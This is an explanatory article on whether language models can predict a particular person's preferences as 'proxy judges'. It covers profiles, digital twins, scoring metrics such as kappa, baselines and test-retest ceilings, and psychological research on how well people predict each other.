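# Can a language model judge what a particular person would prefer?

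## What it means to judge on someone else's behalf

A proxy judge is a person or program that states what somebody else would prefer. People have long done this for each other, as when a husband orders for his wife while she parks the car, or relatives decide for a patient who cannot speak. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge what a person would prefer, and they often use the model's answer in place of the person's own.

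In a typical case, a 61-year-old retired bus driver in Leeds has filled in a page about himself. He is married, left school at sixteen, uses a chatbot about once a month, and has written that an AI should answer the question and then stop. He asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" and gets two answers. Answer A is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. Answer B takes 53 words and amounts to "it depends on the taste of the person". An evaluator pastes the man's page, his question and both answers into a language model and asks it to reply with the letter of the answer he would most likely prefer.

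The man is invented. The question and the answers are real: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, print them as an example of a pair that divided human raters because of its difference in length. The instruction follows the one that Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave to their models in an early test of the idea. The man is the target person, the one whose preference the judge has to predict, and the page about him is the profile. (He is doing some proxy judging himself, since the necklace is for someone else.)

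### How a language model becomes a judge

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, which developers train on large amounts of text. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The trained network can continue almost any text, including a question. Developers then train it further, often with a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and the training rewards the kinds of answers they liked. This step matters for proxy judging because it uses the preferences of many raters, and the retired bus driver is not one of them.

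To use such a model as a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt containing the text to assess and the standard to apply. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical standards. The judge can score one text alone, choose between two, or rank a list; *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls these pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. The necklace case is pairwise. Many judges are ordinary chatbot models with a carefully written prompt, though some groups train models specifically for judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the practice for evaluating chatbots, and the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) is still used.

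Money and time explain most of its popularity. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people to describe themselves, chat with language models and rate the replies. At £9 an hour and an average of 70 minutes each, the participants' pay alone comes to roughly £15,750, and the collection took a month. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) puts the price of repeating one suite of consistency checks with human experts at about $81,981 and 100 days, against a negligible computing bill. (At the pace it assumes, 260 word fragments a minute, the hundred days leave a single expert no time to sleep.)

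Sometimes it is also impractical to ask the person. A podcast service that wants to compare two recommendation systems has its listeners' histories, but it cannot ask each listener about every episode. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) condenses each listening history into a written profile and has a model judge the recommendations against it, without involving the listener.

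### Better, more popular, or preferred by this person

Which necklace answer should win? Three different questions hide in that one, and evaluators often run them together.

One question is which answer is better. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose judging this in order. An answer must first do what the user asked, and then be factually and logically correct. Style decides only between answers that pass both tests. If the user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it attempts to answer the question, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true. Both necklace answers address the question, and assuming neither contains an error, they tie on substance.

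An evaluator can find out which answer most people prefer by counting. If the evaluator shows the pair to a hundred people and 62 choose the long one, A wins. Builders of training data commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a split of 62 to 38 produces the same label as a split of 99 to 1. Zhang and colleagues object to this practice because it treats the dissenters as noise when they may simply have different tastes.

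Suppose the man himself prefers B because he wanted an answer of only a sentence or two. The same pair of answers then yields a tie, a win for A and a win for B, and none of those verdicts is a mistake.

The difference between these questions grows if the long answer, A, contains an error, such as a claim that silver never tarnishes. B is now the better answer, but the crowd may still choose A, because raters can favour a reply that is longer or sounds more plausible, as Tan and colleagues warn. A second user, who likes thorough answers and knows nothing about silver, would also choose A and be content with it. A proxy judge that picks B for her because it is more accurate has assessed the answers correctly but mispredicted her preference, since its task includes predicting preferences that people would be better off without.

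"Agreement with human preferences" can refer to the preferences of a crowd or of one person, and the model outputs a single letter either way. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *PERSONAJUDGE* that most model judges aim at the pooled preferences of many raters, and that matching the consensus does not guarantee a faithful imitation of any individual. With the numbers above, a judge that ignored every profile and always returned A would still be right about 62 users in 100. A prediction made with no information about the target person is a generic baseline. Unless a judge beats it, there is no reason to think the profile helped.

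### Labels, profiles and stand-ins

When the retired driver clicks on B, he produces a first-person label, a preference stated by the person who has it. When a neighbour, a paid rater or a language model reads his profile and answers B for him, the result is a third-party label. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for emotions, between an author's own report of the emotion in a post and other people's reading of it. They consider third-party labels appropriate when the facts are available to anyone, such as whether a word is a place name, and when the onlookers' reaction is itself of interest, as with insulting language. Preferences, like emotions and opinions, are private, so an outsider can only infer them.

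The type of a preference label depends on whose preference it describes. If a paid rater looks at the necklace answers and reports liking A, that is a valid first-person label about the rater. Using it as evidence about what a bus driver in Leeds would prefer is a mistake. Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM data to keep one person's preferences from being confused with another's. Each participant wrote an opening question, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 and linked it to that participant's profile.

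Profiles vary widely in what they contain. The PRISM version holds basic demographics, experience with language models, a short statement of values, instructions for how an AI should behave, and ratings of how much qualities such as factuality or creativity matter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, mention an everyday equivalent, the settings pages and custom instructions in which users tell a chatbot what they like. He and colleagues gave their model no description of the person, only examples of the rater's earlier choices and, in some conditions, the rater's spoken reasons or a log of how the rater had moved through the task. A profile's relevance to the choice matters more than its length. Dong and colleagues observe that knowing someone is a doctor gives little insight into which drinks that person likes, a problem they call persona sparsity. The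 Leeds profile happens to contain a remark about short answers. Without it, a judge would have only age, marriage, schooling and a former job, and could reach the right letter only by stereotype or luck.

A digital twin is a language model that receives a detailed profile of one real person and has to answer new questions as that person would. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) contrast it with a coarse persona, a model that receives only a few facts, such as age, gender and party, and usually represents a segment of the population. Researchers can combine twins to study any group, but they cannot separate a persona into individuals. A twin's profile may come from a two-hour interview or several hundred survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann used a German household panel with more than 900 question-and-answer pairs per respondent in a single year. They still describe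 every twin as lossy, because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

The border between judging for a person and answering as that person is blurry in practice. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tests 14,000 "synthetic respondents", each built from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, against that participant's own answers to 15 attitude questions. A synthetic respondent, or twin, also differs from a model judge in grammar, because it completes "I prefer" rather than "this user would prefer". Both sentences are still third-party labels, since the "I" doesn't change where the information came from.

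A simulated user is a language model that plays the human in a conversation with another AI system. It writes the human's messages and often rates the assistant afterwards, so it needs a plausible manner as well as plausible tastes. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate requirements and tests both. Evaluators often tell an ordinary chatbot model to act as a user, whereas *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces models trained for the role. A simulated user may not represent anyone in particular. If it works from a real person's profile, it is also a digital twin. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o role-played each of 530 returning PRISM participants through the same tasks that the participants completed themselves.

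### What hangs on the verdict

Developers of personalised assistants are among the main users of such judgments. Personalisation is now standard in AI services with hundreds of millions of users, yet academic researchers often test personalisation methods on simulated users rather than real ones, according to Kirk and colleagues. If the simulations are inaccurate, researchers may choose the wrong method. Errors matter more when a model's verdicts are used in training, where they can serve as the reward that shapes an assistant's behaviour. A judge that misreads the retired driver then trains his assistant to satisfy preferences he does not have.

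Synthetic respondents appeal to market and survey researchers because interviews are slow and expensive, and some groups, such as senior managers, are hard to recruit. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that vendors already sell panels of synthetic respondents on demand; one of them, Simile AI, closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026. Such research can tolerate many errors about individuals if it reports only averages and the errors don't lean in the same direction. But when a firm uses a twin to decide what to offer one customer, averaging no longer offsets the errors.

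Someone who acts for an absent person cannot rely on averaging across many people. A surrogate, often a relative, makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. A software agent that books a hotel while its user sleeps has to choose the room the user would have chosen. The absent person bears the full consequences of a wrong guess, and in the medical case may never be able to correct it.

### How firm is a person's own answer?

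The target person's own choice is the standard for checking a proxy judge, but that choice can change. The driver might choose B today and A next month, after buying a necklace and wishing he had known more about it. A judge that predicted B both times would be right once and wrong once, which is why researchers sometimes ask the same person the same question twice.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) brings together several older explanations for such shifts. One, taken from the psychologist Paul Slovic, is that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations they have in mind at the time. The wording of a question can therefore change their answer. For example, "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices although they describe the same treatment. People also interpret questions differently.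 When asked which necklace answer is more helpful, one user may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean something they can act on. Asking again may not expose the misunderstanding, since each user may keep the same interpretation for years.

What people say they want in a profile may also differ from what they choose. They describe their wishes in general terms, such as "accurate" or "concise", but react to a particular reply with a particular length and layout. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mismatch could arise because people lack insight into what influences them, because researchers measure "concise" in a way that doesn't fit what the person meant, or because the preference depends on the request. The driver's remark about answering and then stopping could be sincere and still be a poor guide to what he wants when he is about to spend money on jewellery.

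Some people have no preference to predict. Following the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964, survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers that people without an opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. If the driver does not care which of the two replies he gets, the correct prediction is indifference, but a format that accepts only A or B cannot record that. In the PERSONAJUDGE data, which He and colleagues collected from 32 trained raters, "neutral" is a third option, so the model has to predict whether a rater has any preference before it predicts which reply the rater prefers.

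## How to score a judge that speaks for another person

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of questions on which the judge's answer matches the target person's own. If the retired driver compares 20 pairs of answers and the judge picks his favourite in 14 of them, it scores 70%. A "neutral" option makes this score ambiguous, because the judge can then give a different answer from the person without picking the opposite winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared research ideas in 150 pairs. They picked opposite winners 10% of the time but gave exactly the same verdict only 63.7% of the time, because one side often declared a tie where the other had a favourite. The same verdicts could therefore be reported as 90% or 64% agreement. Two human raters also picked opposite winners 10% of the time, and their verdicts matched exactly in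 just 44% of cases.

### Chance agreement and distance

Percent agreement is also high whenever nearly everyone gives the same answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tabulates human scores for text summaries, and 89% of the consistency scores were 5 out of 5. A program that always printed "5", without reading the summaries, would agree with the humans 89% of the time.

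Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. Suppose that over 100 pairs the driver picks the shorter answer 80 times, the judge picks it 90 times, and the two match on 80 pairs. By chance they would match on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program that always prints "5" gets a kappa of 0.

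With ratings, a near miss should cost less than a wild one. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use a common score based on distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute difference ÷ range of the scale)

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was one minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. On this measure, answers that use no information about the person can still score fairly high. Across the outcomes tested, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about anybody scored 0.734, and random responses scored 0.629. On a 7-point scale, a twin that always answered 4 would score 0.71 if people used all seven points equally often.

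### Correlation across questions and between people

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. With x for the real ratings, y for the predicted ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result depends on which ratings the sum includes. In the invented example below, four people rate from 1 to 7 how much four qualities of an AI's answer matter to them. Each cell gives the real rating, then the prediction.

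| Quality | Driver | Nurse | Student | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 7 / 7 | 7 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 6 / 6 |
| Clearly laid out | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Funny | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Flattering | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

The predictions capture the fact that people care more about errors than about flattery, but contain nothing about who cares more than whom. Within each column, the correlation across questions is 0.98 for the driver, 0.93 for the nurse, 0.87 for the student and 0.98 for the chef. Within each of the four rows, the correlation across people is exactly zero. The distance score of 0.92 doesn't show this problem, because predicting each row's average for everyone would also score 0.92.

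Peng and colleagues emphasise this between-person correlation, which averaged 0.20 for their GPT-4.1 twins. They note that an earlier study of twins reported a much higher figure because it calculated the correlation across questions for each participant. The distinction is basic for a proxy judge, because a high correlation across questions doesn't show whether the driver likes short answers more than the nurse does.

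Between-person correlation ignores errors that are the same for everyone. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, and their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins rank the two people correctly but get both ratings wrong. On one real question of this kind, Peng and colleagues found that replacing a demographic sketch with the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. An evaluator who needs the actual ratings as well as the order has to report both correlation and accuracy.

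### The generic baseline

Some questions hardly need a judge. Almost everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, or a helpful reply to gibberish. Suppose that 80% of an evaluator's pairs contain an answer that everyone prefers, and that people divide evenly over the other 20%. A judge that spots the universal favourite 95% of the time and guesses on the rest scores

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

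This judge therefore reaches 86% agreement with no knowledge of any individual. Kappa doesn't reveal the problem either. If the universal favourite is A as often as B, the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, so kappa is a respectable 0.72. Kappa corrects for a habit of answering "A", but not for knowledge of what people in general like.

The remedy is to score a generic baseline on the same questions. A baseline that always chooses the popular answer would score 90% here, four points more than the judge. Scoring the divided pairs separately is equally informative, since the judge gets 50% of them right.

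*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that real language-model judges also did worse than a baseline in predictions taken from four public datasets. The baseline gave each person the average answer of other participants to the same question, and it beat the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1 and included one that its developers had trained on 170 social science studies. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that used such predictions. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

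Ahn and colleagues also offer a score that a judge cannot raise by giving everyone the average answer to a question. They subtract each question's human average from both the real answers and the predictions, correlate what remains, and square the result. GPT-4.1 with full profiles scored 4.44% on the same studies that Peng and colleagues ran.

An average of other people's answers is available only if other people have answered the same question, which is rarely so when an assistant has just written two new replies. The usual substitute is the same model without the profile. That works for an ordinary chatbot model, but it can mislead when developers have trained the judge to rely on profiles, because the judge was never trained to work without one. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect. They attached small trainable networks to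 a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained the system to sort news articles into 15 categories using six items from the user's history. Deleting the history afterwards lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but the system with the history was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without histories from the start. Sorting articles is a different task from predicting preferences, but deleting the profile from a trained judge could similarly exaggerate how much the profile helps.

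### Giving the judge the wrong profile

A judge could beat its baseline simply because having any profile changes its answers. For example, a page of personal details might push a model towards plainer replies, whoever the page describes. The shuffled-profile test checks for this. The evaluator gives the judge another person's profile, keeps the question and the target person's real answer, and scores the judge again. If the judge predicts a driver's choices as well from a law student's profile as from the driver's own, it was not using anything particular to the driver.

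*UXBench Pro* (2026) applied a version of this test to a model that evaluates personalised replies. The evaluator preferred the unpersonalised reply in 62.5% of comparisons without a profile and in 54.8% with the user's true profile. A scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift. *UXBench Pro* concludes that the match between user and profile caused the shift, but about 3.3 points of it remained with the scrambled profile.

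Another version doesn't require running the model again. Ahn and colleagues kept the existing predictions and reassigned each participant's set to another participant in the same study. Over 10,000 reassignments, the 4.44% fell to at most 0.036%. The GPT-4.1 twins were therefore using information about the right person, though that information explained very little of how people differed.

The choice of stranger matters a great deal because a random stranger differs from the target person in interests as well as tastes. Accuracy may therefore drop only because the replacement profile is off-topic. Romanova and colleagues tested this by replacing users' histories with progressively closer substitutes.

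| History given to the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched to the user's in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a system trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

When the standard test replaces a person's history with a random user's, the score drops by 10.1 points, which suggests strong personalisation. The drop is 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 with the matched articles. Most of the 10.1-point drop comes from harm done by the wrong history, because the random user's articles leave the system 7.9 points worse off than one that never had a history. When Romanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with people whose data was not used in training, the advantage of a person's own history over a similar user's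 was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

A close substitute makes the test harder to pass and its result harder to interpret. If two retired drivers in Leeds both prefer short answers, either man's profile should predict the other's choices, so a small drop in the score after swapping them would not prove that the judge ignores profiles. Romanova and colleagues accept that they cannot separate identity from shared preferences with their matched histories. It therefore makes sense to report results for several levels of substitution. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does this by replacing single records with other users' records that have similar content, then with random ones, and finally by replacing whole profiles.

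### How high a perfect judge could score

People contradict themselves, so a score of 100% is out of reach. Normalised accuracy adjusts for this:

normalised accuracy = judge's accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

A judge's accuracy can be divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, so a judge with 72% accuracy scores 0.90 if people repeat their answers 80% of the time. The 85% reported for digital twins in an interview study of 1,052 people is this kind of score. However, the division does not correct for what a judge knows about people in general. In one dataset, people reproduced their earlier answers with 81.6% accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini reached 89.0% of that level, and Ahn and colleagues calculated that the average of other people's answers reached 92.6%.

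It is also tempting to read 1.0 as the maximum. Suppose the driver has a stable preference on every pair, and on any one occasion he reports it with probability q and slips with probability 1 − q. If the slips are independent, his answers on two occasions match when both are true to his preference or both are slips. His retest agreement a is therefore

a = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = ½ × [1 + √(2a − 1)]

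If a person's retest agreement is 80%, the probability q that any one answer reflects his stable preference is (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.887. A judge who knew his stable preferences would therefore match his answers about 89% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because either of his two answers can contain a slip, whereas the judge's prediction contains none. The judge's normalised accuracy would be 0.887 / 0.8, or about 1.11.

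The 89% ceiling assumes the driver is equally likely to slip on every question. Suppose instead that he is certain about 60% of the pairs and indifferent about the other 40%, so he picks at random on those. His retest agreement is still 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%, but a perfect judge now also scores 80%, because nobody can predict a random pick. If slips are independent, the ceiling is therefore between 80% and 89%, depending on how the slips are distributed across questions.

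*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people returned after three days to pairs of replies to their own ChatGPT questions. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The formula then gives a ceiling of 80%. When people had first called one reply "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time, for a ceiling of about 85%. When they had called it only "slightly better", they repeated it 58.6% of the time, for a ceiling of about 71%. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone would allow an overall ceiling anywhere from about 69% to 88%. The returning participants could also answer "about the same", which the two-option formula leaves out. Still, a judge that agrees with such users 75% of the time may be close to the highest score it could reach.

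Slips may not be independent. If the driver remembers what he clicked three days ago, he may repeat a slip, which raises both his retest agreement and the calculated ceiling. If he has since learned something about silver and changed his mind, the formula counts the change as a slip.

Correlations have a ceiling too. Write a person's rating as y = t + e, where t is the stable part and e is the slip on that day. Reliability is the stable share of the variation between people:

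reliability = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)]

If the slips are independent and equally large on both occasions, two ratings by the same people share only t, and the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability. A perfect judge predicts t itself, so its predictions correlate with y at var(t) / √(var(t) × [var(t) + var(e)]), which simplifies to the square root of the reliability.

Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612 in a survey that asked the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. This puts the ceiling for a perfect judge at a correlation of 0.78. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions for that survey had a squared correlation of 5.28%, which is a correlation of 0.23, or 29% of the ceiling. The paper reports 9% because it compares the squared correlation with the squared ceiling. Both percentages are correct, so a reader who sees "percent of the ceiling" has to check whether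 the correlations were squared.

### Matching a crowd and matching a person

Many studies compare a model with the average of several raters instead of with one person's answer, and this alone can make the model look better. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a system that predicts from a photograph how safe a street feels, and collected 3,669 human ratings of 494 photographs. The same predictions had a correlation of 0.125 with the individual ratings and 0.262 with each photograph's average rating. The second correlation was higher because averaging had removed much of the disagreement between raters.

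A result about GPT-5 shows how much the two achievements can differ. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied where in a chatbot's reply an advertisement would fit. They asked 36 people in China to rate, from 1 to 5, all 310 combinations of ten kinds of advertisement and 31 possible positions across seven replies. GPT-5's ratings of the same combinations had a correlation of 0.66 with the human averages. They also compared each participant's ratings with the average of the other 35, and found that GPT-5 tracked the group average better than 29 of the 36 participants did.

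A participant who scores badly in that comparison has unusual opinions about advertisements, but she may still know her own opinions perfectly. If she dislikes hotel advertisements wherever they appear, her ratings will differ from the average, and GPT-5, whose ratings don't reflect that dislike, will score higher than she does. It would still do worse than she would at stating her own preferences. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 no profiles and did not ask it to predict any one participant, so their result shows that it can estimate a consensus but doesn't measure how well it works as a proxy judge. They similarly suggest that training may steer models towards aggregate preferences, while individual judgments contain their own variation.

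The reliability formula for an average makes the difference precise. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use this version for the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)/k]

Now t is the common view of an item, such as the phrase "a chiseled jawline", and e is everything that sets one rater apart from that view, including slips and lasting differences in taste. When the target is a crowd, those differences are noise that averaging removes, but a judge that speaks for the driver has to predict them.

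Wan and colleagues therefore compare models with two human reference points: the correlation of a typical rater with the average of the others, and the square root of the reliability, which a model would reach if it recovered the common view perfectly. For descriptions of women and of non-binary people, the 16 models they tested clustered around or above the typical rater. In such a study, "as good as a human" means as good as one person at guessing the consensus, which can be well below what is attainable. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 tracks the group average about as well as the combined ratings of two randomly chosen participants. Adding more people to that pair improved the match substantially, while combining several model judges improved it only modestly.

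How many raters does a dependable average need? If a single rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has

reliability of k ratings = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) estimated R for preference scores in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They had 94 people in the United States rate pairs of replies to 100 prompts from the PRISM data on the same kind of slider. Some read the replies and others heard them. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Three or four raters were enough for reliability conventionally called moderate, and about nine raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech, close to or just inside the conventional "good" range. Earlier studies of preference data mostly reported how often single raters agree, from 60% for music to 77% for text summaries, which does not show how much extra raters would help.

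The street photographs are a harder case. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that with one rating per photograph, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.37. Ten ratings raise the limit to 0.78, and twenty to 0.87. They collected an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph, which puts the limit at 0.74, so their system's correlation of 0.262 was 35% of that limit.

Some pairs of replies need fewer human raters than others. Broukhim and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o gave two replies very different scores, one person's rating agreed with the full panel on the winner for 76% to 78% of prompts. When GPT-4o's scores were close, agreement fell to between 49% and 52%, which is about chance. An evaluator can use the gap between the model's scores to decide how to divide the budget for human ratings among pairs.

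Nine raters would give a fair estimate of what people in general think of the two necklace answers, but they would not make the driver's own answer more reliable. To do that, the evaluator has to ask him again. The same formula applies, with repeated answers in place of raters. Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612. Averaging two answers from each person would raise that reliability to 0.76 and would raise the highest correlation a judge could reach from 0.78 to 0.87, provided that people are not just repeating what they remember saying.

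## How well people predict what other people want

The retired driver's wife has heard him grumble about long-winded answers for decades, so she should judge his preferences better than a model with one page about him. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on predicting other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. In one that tested the effect of familiarity, people guessed how someone else would rate 21 opinion statements on a 7-point scale, such as whether that person would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some guessed for a romantic partner they had been with for about 11 years on average, and others guessed for a stranger after a short introduction.

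Without advice on method, partners missed the real rating by 1.71 points on average and strangers by 1.97. As distance scores these are 0.72 and 0.67, a small difference given that the partners had been together for eleven years. Partners guessed the exact rating on 4.6 of the 21 statements and strangers on 3.4, while random picks would get 3 right. The difference was clearer in the correlation across statements, which was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Partners believed they had guessed 13.4 ratings exactly, nearly three times the true number.

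### People start from themselves

Nicholas Epley and three colleagues published one explanation for such errors in 2004. On their account, people predict someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting for the differences they can think of, but they tend to stop adjusting too soon. Having less time, motivation or attention leaves the prediction closer to their own view. If the driver's wife likes thorough answers herself, she starts from the long answer, A, and may not get as far as B if she is in a hurry.

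Psychologists call this egocentric projection, and it is not always a mistake. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own. Suppose the driver and his wife agree on 80 of 100 pairs of answers. If she gives her own preference every time, she scores 80%. If she instead switches her answer on 30 pairs to allow for his different taste, she gains a point for each pair where they differ and loses a point for each pair where they agree. Her score improves only if they differ on more than half of the pairs she switches. If she chose those pairs at random, they would differ on about 6 of them, and her score would fall to 62%.

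Less projection can therefore mean less accuracy, and researchers can tell whether it does only by comparing each guess with the target person's own report. The psychologist William Ickes developed a well-known method for making this comparison with passing thoughts and feelings, and called the skill of guessing them empathic accuracy. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stopping it to write down any thought or feeling they remember having at that point. The other person watches the same recording and guesses what the first was thinking or feeling at each stop. Independent raters give each guess 0 points if it is essentially different from what the first person wrote, 1 if it is somewhat similar and 2 if it is essentially the same, and the total becomes a percentage of the maximum. The first person's note is a first-person label, but the score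 also depends on how similar the raters think the guess is to that note.

### Imagining the answer and asking for it

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes. When Eyal and colleagues described their experiments to 336 online workers, 68% expected people given that instruction to predict more accurately than people who weren't.

The first 15 experiments used standard tests in which participants judged strangers. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in 24 photographs of faces or postures, chose a word for the expression in 36 pictures of eyes, sorted 20 filmed smiles into genuine and fake, or judged whether 10 people on video were telling the truth. The researchers told one group to adopt the perspective of the person in the picture, as if they were that person, and gave a control group no special instructions. The first group reported trying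 harder to take the other's perspective and took longer. Across the 15 experiments, they were slightly less accurate than the control group (d = −0.26, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group). Their confidence was lower by a similar amount. Results from single experiments were inconsistent. On the smile test, the instruction significantly lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in another.

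The instruction did reduce self-centred error in a task that some of the participants also completed. In this task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Anyone who favours the red one is using knowledge that Vicki lacks, and participants given the instruction did this less (d = −0.28). But the participant's own knowledge always points to the wrong answer in this task, so relying on it less has to help. Relying less on one's own view may not help with predicting preferences, as the driver and his wife illustrate.

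Participants in nine further experiments knew each other or had at least talked. They predicted how much a partner liked 37 activities, such as bowling and washing dishes, or a new acquaintance's taste in films, jokes, videos or art. In most of these experiments, the researchers told one group to think carefully about the other person's personality, background and tastes. Average errors were again slightly larger with the instruction (d = 0.16), while correlations, exact matches and confidence did not reliably change. In seven of the nine, another group had to assume that the other person's views were identical to their own. This made their predictions much more self-centred but not significantly less accurate. Over all 25 experiments, the instruction to imagine the other's view reduced accuracy (effect −0.23, uncertainty interval −0.32 to −0.13).

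The last experiment also let some participants question the person whose ratings they were predicting. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's ratings of 20 opinion statements, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some used whatever strategy they liked, and others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest had five minutes to ask their partner about either all the statements or half of them. The partner answered in words, so the predictor still had to convert an answer such as "I'd quite like that" into a number.

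| What the predictor did first | Average error | Correlation across statements | Exact matches out of 20 | Exact matches they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
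| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who had asked about every statement were barely more confident than people who had imagined the other person's perspective. Those who asked about half the statements improved on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest. Eyal and colleagues had expected this because the statements in the questionnaire have little to do with each other. A written profile has the same limitation. The driver's remark about short answers helps with the necklace question only if his preference for brevity also applies to shopping.

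The control groups were also trying to predict another person, so the experiments show only that a reminder to consider the other person didn't improve predictions people were already making. Such a reminder might well help a politician who would otherwise ignore what voters want, as Eyal and colleagues point out. Prompts for digital twins contain much the same instruction, though a language model's errors may not resemble a spouse's.

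### Relatives who decide for patients

Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient often cannot ask what the patient wants. In much of the United States, the law directs these surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen if able to decide, which is called the substituted judgment standard. An unconscious patient cannot confirm whether the surrogate chose correctly, so researchers give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers.

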